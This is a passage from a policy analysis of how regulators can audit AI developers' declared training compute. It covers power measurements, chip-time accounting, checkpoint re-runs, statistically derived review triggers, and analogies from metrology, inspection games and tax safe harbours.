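These percentages probably would not hold for a frontier run. The researcher calibrated and tested the estimator on the same two V100s, reading power from their built-in sensors. An auditor would have to calibrate on one set of machines and measure another, probably with separate meters. The V100 is also several generations old, and frontier runs use far more chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384. Each V100 held a complete copy of its model, whereas developers have to split large models across many chips, which creates far more traffic between them. All the simulated jobs used the same 16-bit format, and none involved real data.

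The same researcher had earlier tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small NVIDIA GPU. Of 26 configurations, 21 passed the 80% test, and these were repeatedly split at random into 14 for calibration and 7 for testing. The mean absolute error was 4.5%, but 59% of the splits contained at least one configuration that was off by more than 10%. The error seems to have been greater on the larger hardware, but the published figure for that hardware is a median rather than a mean, and the workloads differed. Two small experiments cannot show how the error would change with thousands of chips.

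### Accounting for all the chip time in a data centre

An auditor with access to a whole data centre can check whether the declared jobs explain all of its chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the auditor checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a large undeclared run. This measures the unexplained chip time, which limits how much training the operator could have left out.

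Counting the chip-hours is the easier part. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the servers, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect them. The auditor must then rearrange the hardware formula to work out how many chip-hours each declared job should have taken:

chip-hours = C / (H · U)

Chip utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90% across all kinds of work, according to Baker and colleagues, and there is no simple way to deduce it from outside measurements. If the auditor assumes too low a figure, an efficient operator could finish its declared jobs early and use the spare chip time for undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high utilisation, but an honest, less efficient operator will then be unable to account for all its chip hours.

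Llama 3.1 405B shows how large this effect can be. Its detailed count corresponds to 28.5 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. If the auditor assumes 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as already common in training, the same run explains only 22.8 million hours. The other 5.7 million would be enough, at 50% utilisation, for another 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. An honest operator would appear to have room for a hidden model at the EU's upper threshold. In general,

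unexplained compute = C · (assumed utilisation / actual utilisation − 1)

The unexplained amount grows with the total work a data centre does, while the legal threshold stays fixed. If a data centre performs 10^26 FLOP of declared work and the auditor assumes a utilisation 10% above the actual one, 10^25 FLOP is left unexplained. The method is therefore least precise, in absolute terms, at the largest data centres, where frontier training is most likely.

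An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by looking at the utilisation of similar jobs on similar clusters, or by modelling the job in detail to work out the best achievable utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could also help the operator reach the assumed utilisation, but they still expect significant error bars. Alternatively, the auditor can estimate the operations from power readings and limit how many the operator may attribute to recomputation. This avoids assuming a utilisation, but brings back the problem of estimating the energy per operation.

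### Re-running parts of the training

Partial re-running requires the most access. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and keeps the code and data. An auditor picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If they agree, the logged steps probably took place. The auditor can then estimate total compute by multiplying the compute used per step by the number of steps.

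Re-running a sample of the logged segments is usually enough to find widespread false entries. If 5% of the segments are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But re-running cannot reveal training that the developer left out of the log, so Scher and Thiergart combine it with accounting for chip time. The re-run also has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival states, though a domestic regulator might find it easier.

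Even an honest re-run will rarely match the checkpoint exactly, because computers round after each operation and the result depends on the order of operations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number and the answer is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the final sum rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run or with different chips or software. After one training step the parameters differ slightly, and each later step starts from that difference.

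A re-run performs the same number of operations as the original run but produces different parameter values. A tolerance for re-runs therefore limits how far the new parameters may be from the saved ones, and it cannot be converted into a percentage of training compute. Auditors can set this tolerance in two ways.

One way to set a tolerance is to measure how much honest re-runs vary. The auditor repeats some segments of the training run several times on the declared type of chip and records how much the results differ, relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment. As a hypothetical example, if honest re-runs differ by up to 1% and re-runs with the wrong data differ by at least 20%, a tolerance of 3% would separate the two. The right tolerance would depend on the chips, the software and the length of the segment.

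This approach works only if honest variation is much smaller than the differences caused by false records. Baker and colleagues report that this was true in some training experiments, but caution that researchers have done few tests. Shorter segments would give differences less time to build up, but would require more storage. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100 steps takes 81 terabytes.

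The other way is to remove the variation and require an exact match. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a design that does this. The developer publishes digital fingerprints of its data, starting parameters and intermediate results. When challenged, it repeats a step and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the result is correct without revealing the underlying data. The tolerance is zero, so the chips must add numbers in the same order every time.

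Forcing a fixed order slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. The slowdown could be much larger when developers split individual layers across chips, because the existing settings that guarantee a fixed order cut the speed of some exchanges between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this larger slowdown. Their design covers only the pre-training of dense models, not mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away.

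Exact repetition is easier when a model is generating text than when it is training, which matters for auditing synthetic data. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles, including random word choices and rounding, and find a fairly simple remedy for each. Whole-number arithmetic, for instance, avoids most of the rounding problem. For training, they cite Google DeepMind, which used fully deterministic infrastructure for its first Gemini model, so exact repetition appears possible at large scale on at least some hardware.

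### Random error and constant bias

Percentages like these can include two kinds of error. Random error varies from one reading to the next, so it shrinks as the auditor combines readings. If a single reading is typically off by s, the average of n independent readings is off by about s/√n. Bias pushes every reading in the same direction, so taking more readings does not reduce it. If the power meters on 10,000 chips are each randomly off by 10%, their combined total is off by about 0.1%. But if the auditor's figure for the energy per operation is 10% too high, the compute estimate will be about 9% too low, however many meters there are.

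Much of the error in the V100 experiment seems to have been bias tied to particular workloads. For many configurations, the median estimate across ten runs was still more than 20% off. On the Jetson, overcounts and undercounts nearly cancelled out across configurations, leaving an average error of −0.4%. That low average does not help a developer whose single run is of a kind that the estimator overcounts.

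Auditors can correct for a bias once they have measured it. For Llama 3.1 405B, hardware-based counts were 3% to 16% higher than the detailed count, but one run is too few to tell how much of that difference would recur. If auditors found a similar difference in dozens of runs with known totals, they could reduce their hardware-based counts accordingly, and a tolerance would need to cover only the remaining variation.

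Comparing two methods can also expose a bias if they do not share the same inputs. Estimates from a cloud bill and from a data-centre account both rely on peak speed and an assumed utilisation, so they can agree and both be wrong. A recalculation from documents and an estimate from separately calibrated power meters have much less in common, so their agreement is better evidence that the declared value is right.

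## Calculating the gap that should trigger review

If a developer and an auditor count the same operations, and both know roughly how accurate their methods are, a regulator can calculate how much their figures are likely to differ when both report honestly. It can then set the review trigger at a gap that honest developers will seldom exceed. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on the error estimates. The regulator also needs to rethink the trigger if developers know it and try to stay just below it.

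### From two errors to one trigger

The gap is a ratio, so it is easiest to work with its natural logarithm, written ln. Gaps of 1.25 and 0.8 are equally far from agreement, because in both cases one figure is 1.25 times the other. Their logarithms are the same size (+0.223 and −0.223), although their percentage differences are not (+25% and −20%). Logarithms also make errors easier to combine. The hardware formula multiplies its inputs, so errors in the inputs multiply too, and their logarithms add.

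Let T be the true total, D the declared value and A the audited value. Each figure differs from the true total by some error, d for the developer and a for the auditor:

ln D = ln T + d

ln A = ln T + a

Subtracting one from the other gives the logarithm of the gap:

ln(A/D) = a − d

The true total, which nobody knows, has dropped out. If the two errors are independent and their typical sizes (standard deviations) are σ_D and σ_A, the typical size of the difference between them is

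σ = √(σ_D² + σ_A²)

As an example, take 0.15 for both. About two-thirds of estimates will then be between 14% below and 16% above the true total, if the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A developer with this error would meet the Commission's 30% margin about 95% of the time. For an auditor, 0.15 corresponds to a median error of about 10%, close to the best result in the experiment that estimated compute from the power draw of two chips. Combining the two errors gives

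σ = √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.212

The regulator then chooses a false-alarm rate, the share of honest declarations it is willing to review. Each rate corresponds to a number z, which counts how many standard deviations the trigger lies above zero. For rates of 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%, z is 1.28, 1.64, 2.33 and 3.09. The trigger is

trigger = e^(z·σ)

where e ≈ 2.718 turns the logarithm back into a ratio. A 5% false-alarm rate gives e^(1.64 × 0.212), or about 1.42. For 10% the trigger is 1.31, for 1% it is 1.64, and for 0.1% it is 1.93.

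### What each trigger catches

A higher trigger flags fewer honest developers for review but also misses more understatement. The table assumes that both errors are 0.15 and that a dishonest developer makes the same estimate as an honest one, then divides it by 1.5, 2 or 3 before declaring it.

| Trigger | Honest declarations flagged | Divided by 1.5: flagged | Divided by 2: flagged | Divided by 3: flagged |
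|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 11% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1.42 | 5% | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1.64 | 1% | 34% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 9% | 50% | 97% |

Raising the trigger from 1.3 to 1.42 halves the false alarms, and the regulator still catches 60% of the smallest understatements in the table. A trigger of 2 produces almost no false alarms but misses half of the developers who declare half their compute. If a regulator worries mainly about understatement by a factor of 2 or more, a trigger of 1.64 looks like a reasonable compromise.

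The figures change slightly if the true total is known to be exactly 1.5 times the declared value, because the 1.5 then already includes the developer's error and only the auditor's error is left. A trigger of 1.3 would catch 83% of such cases, and a trigger of 1.42 would catch 64%.

Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, most reviews can concern honest developers. Suppose 100 developers submit declarations and five have understated their compute by a factor of 1.5. With a trigger of 1.42, the regulator will flag about five of the 95 honest developers and three of the five dishonest ones. This may be acceptable if a first review is only a request for logs. If the review delays a product launch, the regulator will probably want a higher trigger.

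A more accurate auditor detects much more underreporting, up to a point. With an auditor's error of 0.30, the 5% trigger is 1.74 and catches only a third of developers who divide their compute by 1.5. With an error of 0.05, the trigger falls to 1.30 and catches 82%. A perfect auditor would lower the trigger only to 1.28 and catch 86%, because the developer's own honest error remains.

The formula also assumes that neither method has a constant bias. If the auditor's method overestimates compute by 10% and nobody corrects for it, a trigger of 1.42 flags 11% of honest developers instead of 5%. A bias of this size is plausible, since hardware-based counts of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute were 3% to 16% above the detailed count.

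The two errors are also not always independent. If the developer and the auditor use the same wrong token count, that error cancels out when they compare results, so the gap looks small even though both figures are wrong.

Real errors are also likely to include more extreme cases than a normal distribution predicts. For example, the single mistake of counting the GPU hours of all three Llama 3.1 models for the largest one produces a gap of 1.47. The 0.05% in the table is therefore best read as "very rare", and a regulator should replace all these rates with observed ones once it has audited enough runs.

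### Guard bands

Metrologists, who study measurement, have long dealt with the similar problem of deciding whether an item meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. The standard guide is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It calls for a decision rule, which documents how measurement uncertainty affects whether an item is accepted or rejected.

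The simplest decision rule compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. The guide calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes. When the measured value is right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is as high as 50%.

A guard band is a margin between the legal limit and the measured value at which the inspector acts. If the margin is inside the limit, the inspector accepts only items that are very probably compliant, which protects the public. A margin outside the limit protects the person being measured, as in OIML's example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or above.

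Another example in the guide is closer to a review trigger. Nandrolone is an anabolic steroid banned as a growth promoter in food-producing animals. Some of these animals produce it naturally, so the threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre rather than zero. To be 95% sure that a sample exceeds the threshold, the laboratory in the example treats readings of 2.37 or more as suspect and sends those samples for a confirmation test. It had estimated its error from only ten samples, so it used a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.64. A regulator that had estimated σ from only ten audits could make the same correction, which would raise the trigger from 1.42 to about 1.48.

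A regulator can also apply guard bands to the Commission's 30% margin. Suppose the auditor's error is 0.15 and the regulator wants to be 95% sure that the true total is more than 1.3 times the declared value. The audited value must then be at least 1.66 times the declared one (1.3 × e^(1.64 × 0.15)). To be 95% sure that the true total is within the margin, the audited value must be no more than about 1.02 times the declared one, a test that nearly half of honest declarations would fail. If the ratio is between 1.02 and 1.66, the audit is inconclusive.

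A gap of 1.5 is unusual enough among honest developers to justify questions, but it is weak evidence that a developer's estimate was off by more than 30%. This is one reason to keep the review trigger separate from the finding of a breach.

The guide also describes a rule for how accurate an inspector's measurements should be before the inspector relies on simple acceptance. In legal metrology, inspectors testing measuring instruments have kept their expanded uncertainty, which is twice the standard deviation, to at most a third of the permitted error. For a permitted error of 30%, the auditor's standard deviation would have to be 5% or less. Few methods available to an outside auditor have been shown to come close to that accuracy.

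OIML assumes that the inspector has already corrected for known biases. It treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, because the right limit depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### The tenfold proposal

The only explicit figure anyone seems to have proposed for compute declarations is much larger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold between a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates as evidence of non-compliance. They would do the same if the estimates conflict with other information about the training.

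Erben and colleagues argue that under-reporting becomes harder as a regulator compares more methods of estimating compute. A developer that lies about its token count must also adjust its reported chip-hours or utilisation to match. The check takes little effort, because the AI Act already allows the regulator to request the necessary documents. The regulator could ask for a fuller justification of each estimate, including all the inputs, or make its own estimate from energy use. Erben and colleagues give no reason for choosing a tenfold gap. They note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, which makes it harder to attribute a mismatch to fraud.

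They also acknowledge that the check would not detect fraudulent reporting, which is its main weakness. A developer could divide both estimates by five, and the two would still agree. Only someone with access to the hardware, or an independent source such as a cloud provider, could tell that both are wrong.

Even a developer that falsifies only one estimate can greatly understate its compute. Suppose its true total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It reports the hardware-based estimate honestly but gives 5 × 10^24 as the parameter-based one. The mismatch is exactly tenfold, so it does not exceed the limit. The harmonic mean of the two, which the study's draft guidance would use, is 9.1 × 10^24. That would put the developer below the EU's threshold of 10^25, even though it used five times that much compute.

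The tenfold limit also seems far higher than it needs to be to allow for honest differences. In the study's comparison of 23 models, the average factor was 1.4 and the standard deviation was 0.68. A factor of 10 is therefore more than 12 standard deviations above the average, and a factor of 4 is nearly four above it. The sample is too small to support a precise limit, but a regulator could reasonably start asking questions at a factor of 3 or 4.

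A tenfold gap between declared and audited values would work badly as a trigger for review, and Erben and colleagues did not propose it as one. A developer with any true total up to 10^26 FLOP could declare just under 10^25 and stay within that gap. With both errors at 0.15, the trigger would catch half of the developers who declared a tenth of their compute and practically none of those who declared a third. Tenfold makes more sense as a level at which an innocent explanation is hardly credible.

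### Declarations close to a legal threshold

The triggers so far treat a gap of 1.4 the same for every developer, although it has legal consequences only for some. Because the Commission's margin runs from 0.7 to 1.3 times the declared value, the true total could be on either side of 10^25 FLOP if the declared value is between

10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 × 10^25

Within this zone, a declaration can meet the accuracy rule without establishing whether the model crossed the threshold. The same calculation for the lower threshold of 10^23 gives a zone from 7.7 × 10^22 to 1.43 × 10^23. Two of the eight example models in the European Commission's guidelines are in that zone: Model B, an image generator, and Model C, a language model at 1.3 × 10^23.

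The uncertainty varies across the zone. If the developer's error is 0.15 and nothing else is known about the model, a declared value of 8 × 10^24 leaves a 7% chance that the true total is above 10^25. At 9 × 10^24 the chance is 24%, and at 1.2 × 10^25 it is 89%.

A regulator might decide to review every developer whose declared value is below the threshold and whose audited value is above it. This rule works well when the declared value is far below the threshold. A developer that declares 5 × 10^24 would be flagged only if its audited value were twice as high, and honest errors almost never produce a gap that large. But the rule would flag 15% of honest developers that declare 8 × 10^24, and 40% of those that declare 9.5 × 10^24.

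A guard band reduces these false alarms. With an auditor's error of 0.15, an audited value of 1.28 × 10^25 or more gives 95% confidence that the true total exceeds the 10^25 threshold. Only 8% of honest developers that declare 9.5 × 10^24 would have an audited value that high. If the audited value is below 7.8 × 10^24, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model did not cross the threshold.

If a developer declares 8 × 10^24 and the auditor finds 1.04 × 10^25, the audited value alone suggests a 60% chance that the model crossed the threshold. But if the regulator considers the declaration as reliable as the audit, the best combined estimate is the geometric mean of the two values, 9.1 × 10^24, and the chance falls to 19%. It is hard to say how much weight the declaration deserves, because a developer so close to the threshold has the most to gain from a small understatement.

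For declarations in this zone, a better measurement helps more than a finely tuned trigger. A regulator could ask every developer in the zone for its utilisation logs, whatever the gap, and apply the ordinary trigger to everyone else. If the logs reduced the auditor's error to 0.05, the range of audited values that leaves the question open would shrink from (7.8–12.8) × 10^24 to (9.2–10.9) × 10^24.

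### Declaring too much

Erben and colleagues are concerned with under-reporting, which lets a developer avoid the duties that come with a high compute total. Over-reporting can also cause trouble in at least two ways, though it looks harmless by comparison because it only adds to the developer's duties.

A company that modifies another company's model relies on the declared value to apply the EU's one-third rule. If the original developer declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true total is 3 × 10^24, the modifier will calculate a threshold of 2 × 10^24 instead of 10^24. It could then use nearly twice the correct threshold without realising that it had become a provider.

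Over-declaration can also hide another training run from an auditor who accounts for all the chip time in a data centre. If a developer declares 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that took 5 × 10^25, the excess covers the chip time needed to train an undeclared model at the EU's threshold of 10^25. In this kind of audit, overstating a run's compute is therefore more suspicious than understating it.

A regulator that wants to catch both understatement and overstatement has to divide its false alarms between them. With both errors at 0.15, triggers at 1.42 and 0.70 would each flag 5% of honest developers, or 10% in total. To keep the total at 5%, the regulator could set the triggers at 1.52 and 0.66, or it could allow 4% for understatement and 1% for overstatement, which gives 1.45 and 0.61.

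A tolerance of plus or minus 30% would flag 11% of honest developers for declaring too little compute and 5% for declaring too much. The rates differ because an audited-to-declared ratio of 0.7 is proportionally further from 1 than a ratio of 1.3 is.

### Pooling several models

Suppose a developer always declares 80% of the true total, apart from its honest errors. Its typical gap is 1/0.8, or 1.25, which is below a trigger of 1.3. Measurement error gives each model a 43% chance of exceeding the trigger, so the developer will pass more often than not.

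Over nine models, at least one would almost certainly exceed 1.3. But this would prove little, because an honest developer with nine models has a 64% chance of exceeding it at least once. The regulator learns more from averaging the logarithms of the nine gaps. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is a third of the error for one model:

0.212 / √9 ≈ 0.071

The trigger for a 5% false-alarm rate falls to e^(1.64 × 0.071), or 1.12. The developer that declares 80% of its compute has an average gap of about 1.25, and the regulator would catch it 93% of the time. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the trigger rises to 1.18 and the detection rate falls to 80%.

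The number of models needed rises quickly as the understatement gets smaller. With a 5% false alarm rate, a regulator needs about eight models to catch 90% of the developers that declare 80% of their compute. It needs about 35 to catch the same share of developers that declare 90%, which may be more large models than one developer will train in many years.

Independence is a strong assumption here. If the auditor uses the same figure for energy per operation or for utilisation every time, its error will be much the same for all nine models. Averaging then reduces only the developer's error, and the typical error of the average is

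√(0.15² + 0.15²/9) ≈ 0.158

The 5% trigger rises to 1.30, and the detection rate drops from 93% to 41%. Even auditing an unlimited number of models would raise the detection rate only to 44%. The regulator can gain from pooling only by varying the auditor's methods or by first measuring the bias on runs whose totals are known.

A regulator that audits developers every year can also calculate the average number of audits before an alarm, called the average run length. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that average run lengths are enough to choose the best test when inspections continue indefinitely and both sides value earlier payoffs more than later ones. With a trigger of 1.42, an honest developer would go through about 20 audits on average before a false alarm, and a developer that declares 80% of its compute would go through fewer than four before a true alarm.

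### When the developer knows the trigger

These calculations assume a fixed understatement, but a developer that knows the test can choose how to cheat. The theory of inspection games, which began with the study of arms control in the 1960s, covers this situation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that a statistical test becomes a game when the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal a violation.

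*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) outlines a way to choose the inspector's test. The inspector first fixes a false-alarm rate and considers only tests that produce that rate. For each test, the inspected party would choose the violation least likely to be detected, so the inspector picks the test with the highest chance of detection in its own worst case. The last step is to find the best false-alarm rate and the probability that the inspected party will cheat at all.

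For example, two tests could be applied to the nine models, one using the average gap and the other using the largest. Each test's trigger is set so that an honest developer has a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole set. A dishonest developer can either declare 80% of the actual compute for every model or halve the figure for one model and report the rest honestly.

| Test | Trigger | Declares 80% for all nine: detected | Halves one of nine: detected |
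|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1.12 | 93% | 29% |
| Largest gap | 1.71 | 48% | 78% |

If the regulator announces that it will look only at the average, a developer with one model just under 2 × 10^25 FLOP can declare half that figure and will probably not be caught. Testing the largest gap is safer, because its worst result is 48%, compared with 29% for testing the average. The regulator could also run both tests and divide the false alarms between them.

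The size of the understatement is a choice too. A developer whose honest estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 has to divide it by only slightly more than 1.1 to get below the threshold, and a trigger of 1.42 would flag it about 11% of the time. At 1.3 × 10^25 the chance is 34%, and at 2 × 10^25 it is 95%. If a review always uncovers deliberate understatement, cheating pays whenever

(1 − P) · benefit > P · penalty

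where P is the chance of being flagged. To deter the developer at 1.3 × 10^25, the penalty must be about twice the benefit of staying below the threshold. At 1.1 × 10^25, it must be nearly eight times the benefit. If the regulator audits only half of all developers, these multiples rise to about 5 and 16. Compute triggers therefore deter large understatements much better than small ones near the threshold.

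A regulator will rarely know what share of developers cheat. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) includes a version of its game that does not need this figure. The defender may use any rule, including a partly random one, that keeps the probability of a false alarm below a fixed limit. Inspectors and honest operators both want to avoid false alarms, which is why *Inspector Leadership* (2009) questions models in which one side's loss is always the other's gain.

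Game theory suggests that a regulator does better to announce its trigger than to keep it secret. An inspector can gain by committing to an announced strategy, which game theorists call inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who randomly times a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. If the inspector commits to this plan, the inspected party acts legally as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector does better than without the commitment. But the inspected party can count the visits, so a regulator that announced exactly three audits a year would lose this protection after the third.

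A developer can exploit a published trigger if it can also predict the audited value. Suppose the auditor always multiplies the chip-hours on a cloud bill by peak speed and a utilisation of 40%. The developer has the same bill, so it can calculate the audited value in advance. With a trigger of 1.42, it can divide that value by 1.41, declare the result and pass every time. The auditor's error no longer puts the developer at risk, and the tolerance lets it declare 29% less than the audited value. A regulator can safely publish the trigger and the false-alarm rate only if some part of the audit stays unpredictable, such as which method the auditor will use or which records it will request.

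## Safe harbours and deemed-compliance bands in tax

Tax authorities publish many of their tolerances, and taxpayers have had decades to learn the limits. Tax poses a similar problem to training compute, because a company declares a price or a profit, an official recalculates it, and the two figures seldom match. Tax law commonly handles the difference in four ways. It can accept a declared figure that falls within a band, offer a simpler test in place of the full calculation, correct every error but penalise only the large ones, or have the tax authority send a query whenever two filings disagree.

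### Bands in which the declared price stands

When two companies in the same group trade with each other, they can choose a price that moves profit to the country with the lower tax. Tax laws therefore require an arm's length price, the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on. Nobody can observe this price directly, so the company estimates it. A tax officer may estimate it again, and the two can disagree in good faith.

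Under section 165 of India's Income-tax Act 2025, in force since April 2026, the price the companies actually used stands if the tax officer's price differs from it by no more than a percentage that the government announces. That percentage can be at most 3% of the actual price (Income Tax Department, *Determination of arm's length price*, 2026). For the assessment year 2025–26, under the previous Act, the Central Government (2025) set it at 1% for wholesale trading and 3% for everything else. The government announced these figures retrospectively, so a company that wanted to stay just inside the band had to guess how wide it would be.

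Suppose an Indian subsidiary charges its foreign parent 100 million rupees for software. If the tax officer values the software at 103 million, the subsidiary pays tax on 100 million. If the officer values it at 104 million, the subsidiary pays tax on the full 104 million, including the 3 million that would have been acceptable on its own.

India uses a wider band for land and buildings. The authorities keep official property values for calculating the stamp duty that buyers pay when they register a purchase. Section 78, in the Income Tax Department's *Special provision for full value of consideration in certain cases* (2026), uses the actual sale price to calculate the seller's tax if the official value is at most 110% of that price. Otherwise, it uses the official value. The Income Tax Department's *Full value of consideration for transfer of assets other than capital assets* (2026) contains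 the same 110% rule for other property, such as a builder's unsold flats.

Both rules have the same form. If D is the declared price, A the official one and b the width of the band, then

taxed value = D if A ≤ (1 + b) · D, and A otherwise

At the edge of the band, the taxed value jumps by b · D. If the declared price is 100, the tax office ignores an official value of 110 but uses one of 111 in full. For a seller who paid 80 for the property, that one extra unit of official value raises the taxable gain from 20 to 31.

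A seller who considers the official value too high can ask for a valuation. If the valuer's figure is even higher, the official value still applies, so the seller cannot end up worse off by asking. Because property prices can rise between the agreement and the registration, Section 78 also lets the seller use the official value on the day of the agreement if the buyer had paid at least part of the price by then through a bank or online. A compute regulator could similarly compare a forecast declared before training with the developer's plan as it stood on the day of the declaration, provided that the developer had a dated record of the plan.

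Both of India's percentages would be too small for compute estimates. If the developer's and the auditor's errors are both 0.15, as in the earlier calculation of a review trigger, the audited value will be more than 3% above the declared value for 44% of honest declarations, and more than 10% above it for about a third. The band would have to be much wider, perhaps the 30% that the European Commission allows developers for their own estimates.

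A wide band creates a different problem near a legal threshold. Suppose the EU deemed a declared value correct whenever the audited value was at most 1.3 times as high. A developer that declared just under 10^25 FLOP would avoid the extra duties even if the auditor found almost 1.3 × 10^25. If the developer could predict the audited value, the band would in effect raise the threshold by 30%, and all the duties would still apply just above that level.

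Tax authorities can tolerate this because a band limits how much revenue they can lose. With a 3% band and, say, a 25% tax rate, a company at the edge of the band saves 0.75% of the price. A legislature could also remove the jump by taxing only the excess over the band, so that an official value of 111 led to a taxed value of 101. Duties under the AI Act are all or nothing, so a compute regulator can neither limit the band's effect in this way nor remove the jump. It could, however, restrict what the band covers, by accepting the declared value as accurate enough for the technical documentation while deciding separately whether the model has crossed the threshold.

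Two other parts of section 165 would transfer well to compute. First, an Indian tax officer may recalculate a price only for a reason such as missing records, unreliable data or a failure to hand over documents on request. Under a similar rule, a developer with poor records could face a review however small the gap between its declared and audited compute. Second, if the tax office changes the price that one company paid to another in its group, and tax was due at source on the payment, the other company's income stays as it was. The EU would need a similar rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Otherwise an audit of one developer could change the status of several others that had relied on its figure in good faith.

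### Safe harbours

In the bands above, someone still has to work out the right price. A safe harbour removes that step for those who meet a simpler condition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes international guidelines on transfer pricing. Its *Revised Section E on Safe Harbours* (2013) describes a safe harbour as a rule for a defined category of taxpayers or transactions that "substitutes simpler obligations for those under the general transfer pricing regime".

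India's safe harbour sets fixed minimum profit margins. Under rule 89 in the Income Tax Department's *Safe harbour for eligible international transactions* (2026), the tax office accepts the declared price of information technology services if the company's operating profit on them is at least 15.5% of its operating expenses. Only companies with up to 20 billion rupees of revenue from these services qualify. The minimum is 15% for data-centre services, 12% for core car parts and 24% for contract research on generic drugs.

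If an IT company with expenses of 1,000 million rupees charges its parent 1,155 million, a margin of 15.5%, the tax office accepts the price without checking what unrelated companies charge. If it charges 1,150 million, its margin is 15% and it does not qualify, although its price is less than half a percent too low, because Rule 89 expressly rules out adding the 3% tolerance to the safe harbour. The company would then have to defend its price under the general rules, where 1,150 million might be acceptable. If the price fell outside the 3% band under those rules, the officer's price would replace it.

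Companies will choose a safe harbour only if its margin is attractive enough. India's previous safe harbours divided IT work into several categories with margins of 17% to 24%, according to KPMG (2026). Companies did not use them widely, and International Tax Review's *India’s TP reset for the digital economy*, a sponsored article, attributes this to the high margins, low revenue limits and overlapping categories. The new rules have a single category and a lower margin. They took effect on 1 April 2026 (KPMG, *India*, 2026), so it is too early to tell whether more companies will use them.

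#### The OECD's objections

The OECD advised against safe harbours in 1995. Many countries introduced them anyway, mostly for small companies and simple transactions, and both tax authorities and taxpayers generally liked the results. In 2013 the OECD accepted them for such cases but kept a list of objections, several of which also apply to tolerance thresholds for compute.

One objection is that companies will use a safe harbour only when it is to their advantage. The OECD gives the example of an efficient company that earns a 15% mark-up at arm's length prices. If the safe harbour requires only 10%, the company can declare 10% and move the other 5% to a country with lower taxes. If companies may choose each year between the safe harbour and the ordinary rules, the state always collects the lower of the two amounts. The OECD suggests making companies give notice in advance or commit for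 several years. India requires a multi-year commitment for IT services. According to Tax Heal's *Rule 91 Income-tax Rules 2026* (2026), an option once validly chosen lasts five years, and the company has to meet the revenue limit only in the first year.

The Commission already gives developers a choice of this kind by letting them use either the hardware-based or the architecture-based method. Suppose the two estimates are unbiased and have independent errors with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. A developer that calculates both and declares the lower one will, on average, understate the true total by about 8% without making a false statement (the expected minimum is σ/√π below the mean on that scale). Following the OECD's advice, a regulator could ask developers to name their method before training begins and to keep to it for their next few models.

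Companies may also rearrange their affairs to qualify for a safe harbour. The OECD warns that if a safe harbour covers small transactions, companies will be tempted to split large ones. A developer could likewise present one training project as several smaller ones, or spread it over several subsidiaries. The Commission prevents some of this by adding up the compute behind all the models that a developer combines.

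The OECD is also concerned about fairness, because two similar, competing companies can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and face quite different burdens. This is hard to avoid with any threshold, and the AI Act has the same problem at 10^25 FLOP.

A safe harbour in one country does not bind any other. If a company follows the Indian margins, its parent's country may still tax the same profit again. The OECD therefore prefers safe harbours that two or more countries have agreed on. Similarly, a developer that used a simplified EU count could not be sure that California would accept the figure. It would help if the two authorities had agreed on the simplification, although their thresholds would still differ.

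The OECD doubts that safe harbours can replace case-by-case analysis for complex, high-risk transactions. Frontier training runs probably belong in this category. A safe harbour for compute would be most useful for developers well below the threshold, whose estimates do not need to be precise.

#### The minimum tax

The OECD has since built safe harbours into a much larger system, the global minimum tax. Large multinationals have to pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country, and a top-up tax covers any shortfall. The full calculation requires many adjustments to a company's accounts. PwC's *OECD announces agreement on a range of new Pillar Two safe harbours* (2026) reports that 147 countries and territories agreed a package of simplifications on 5 January 2026.

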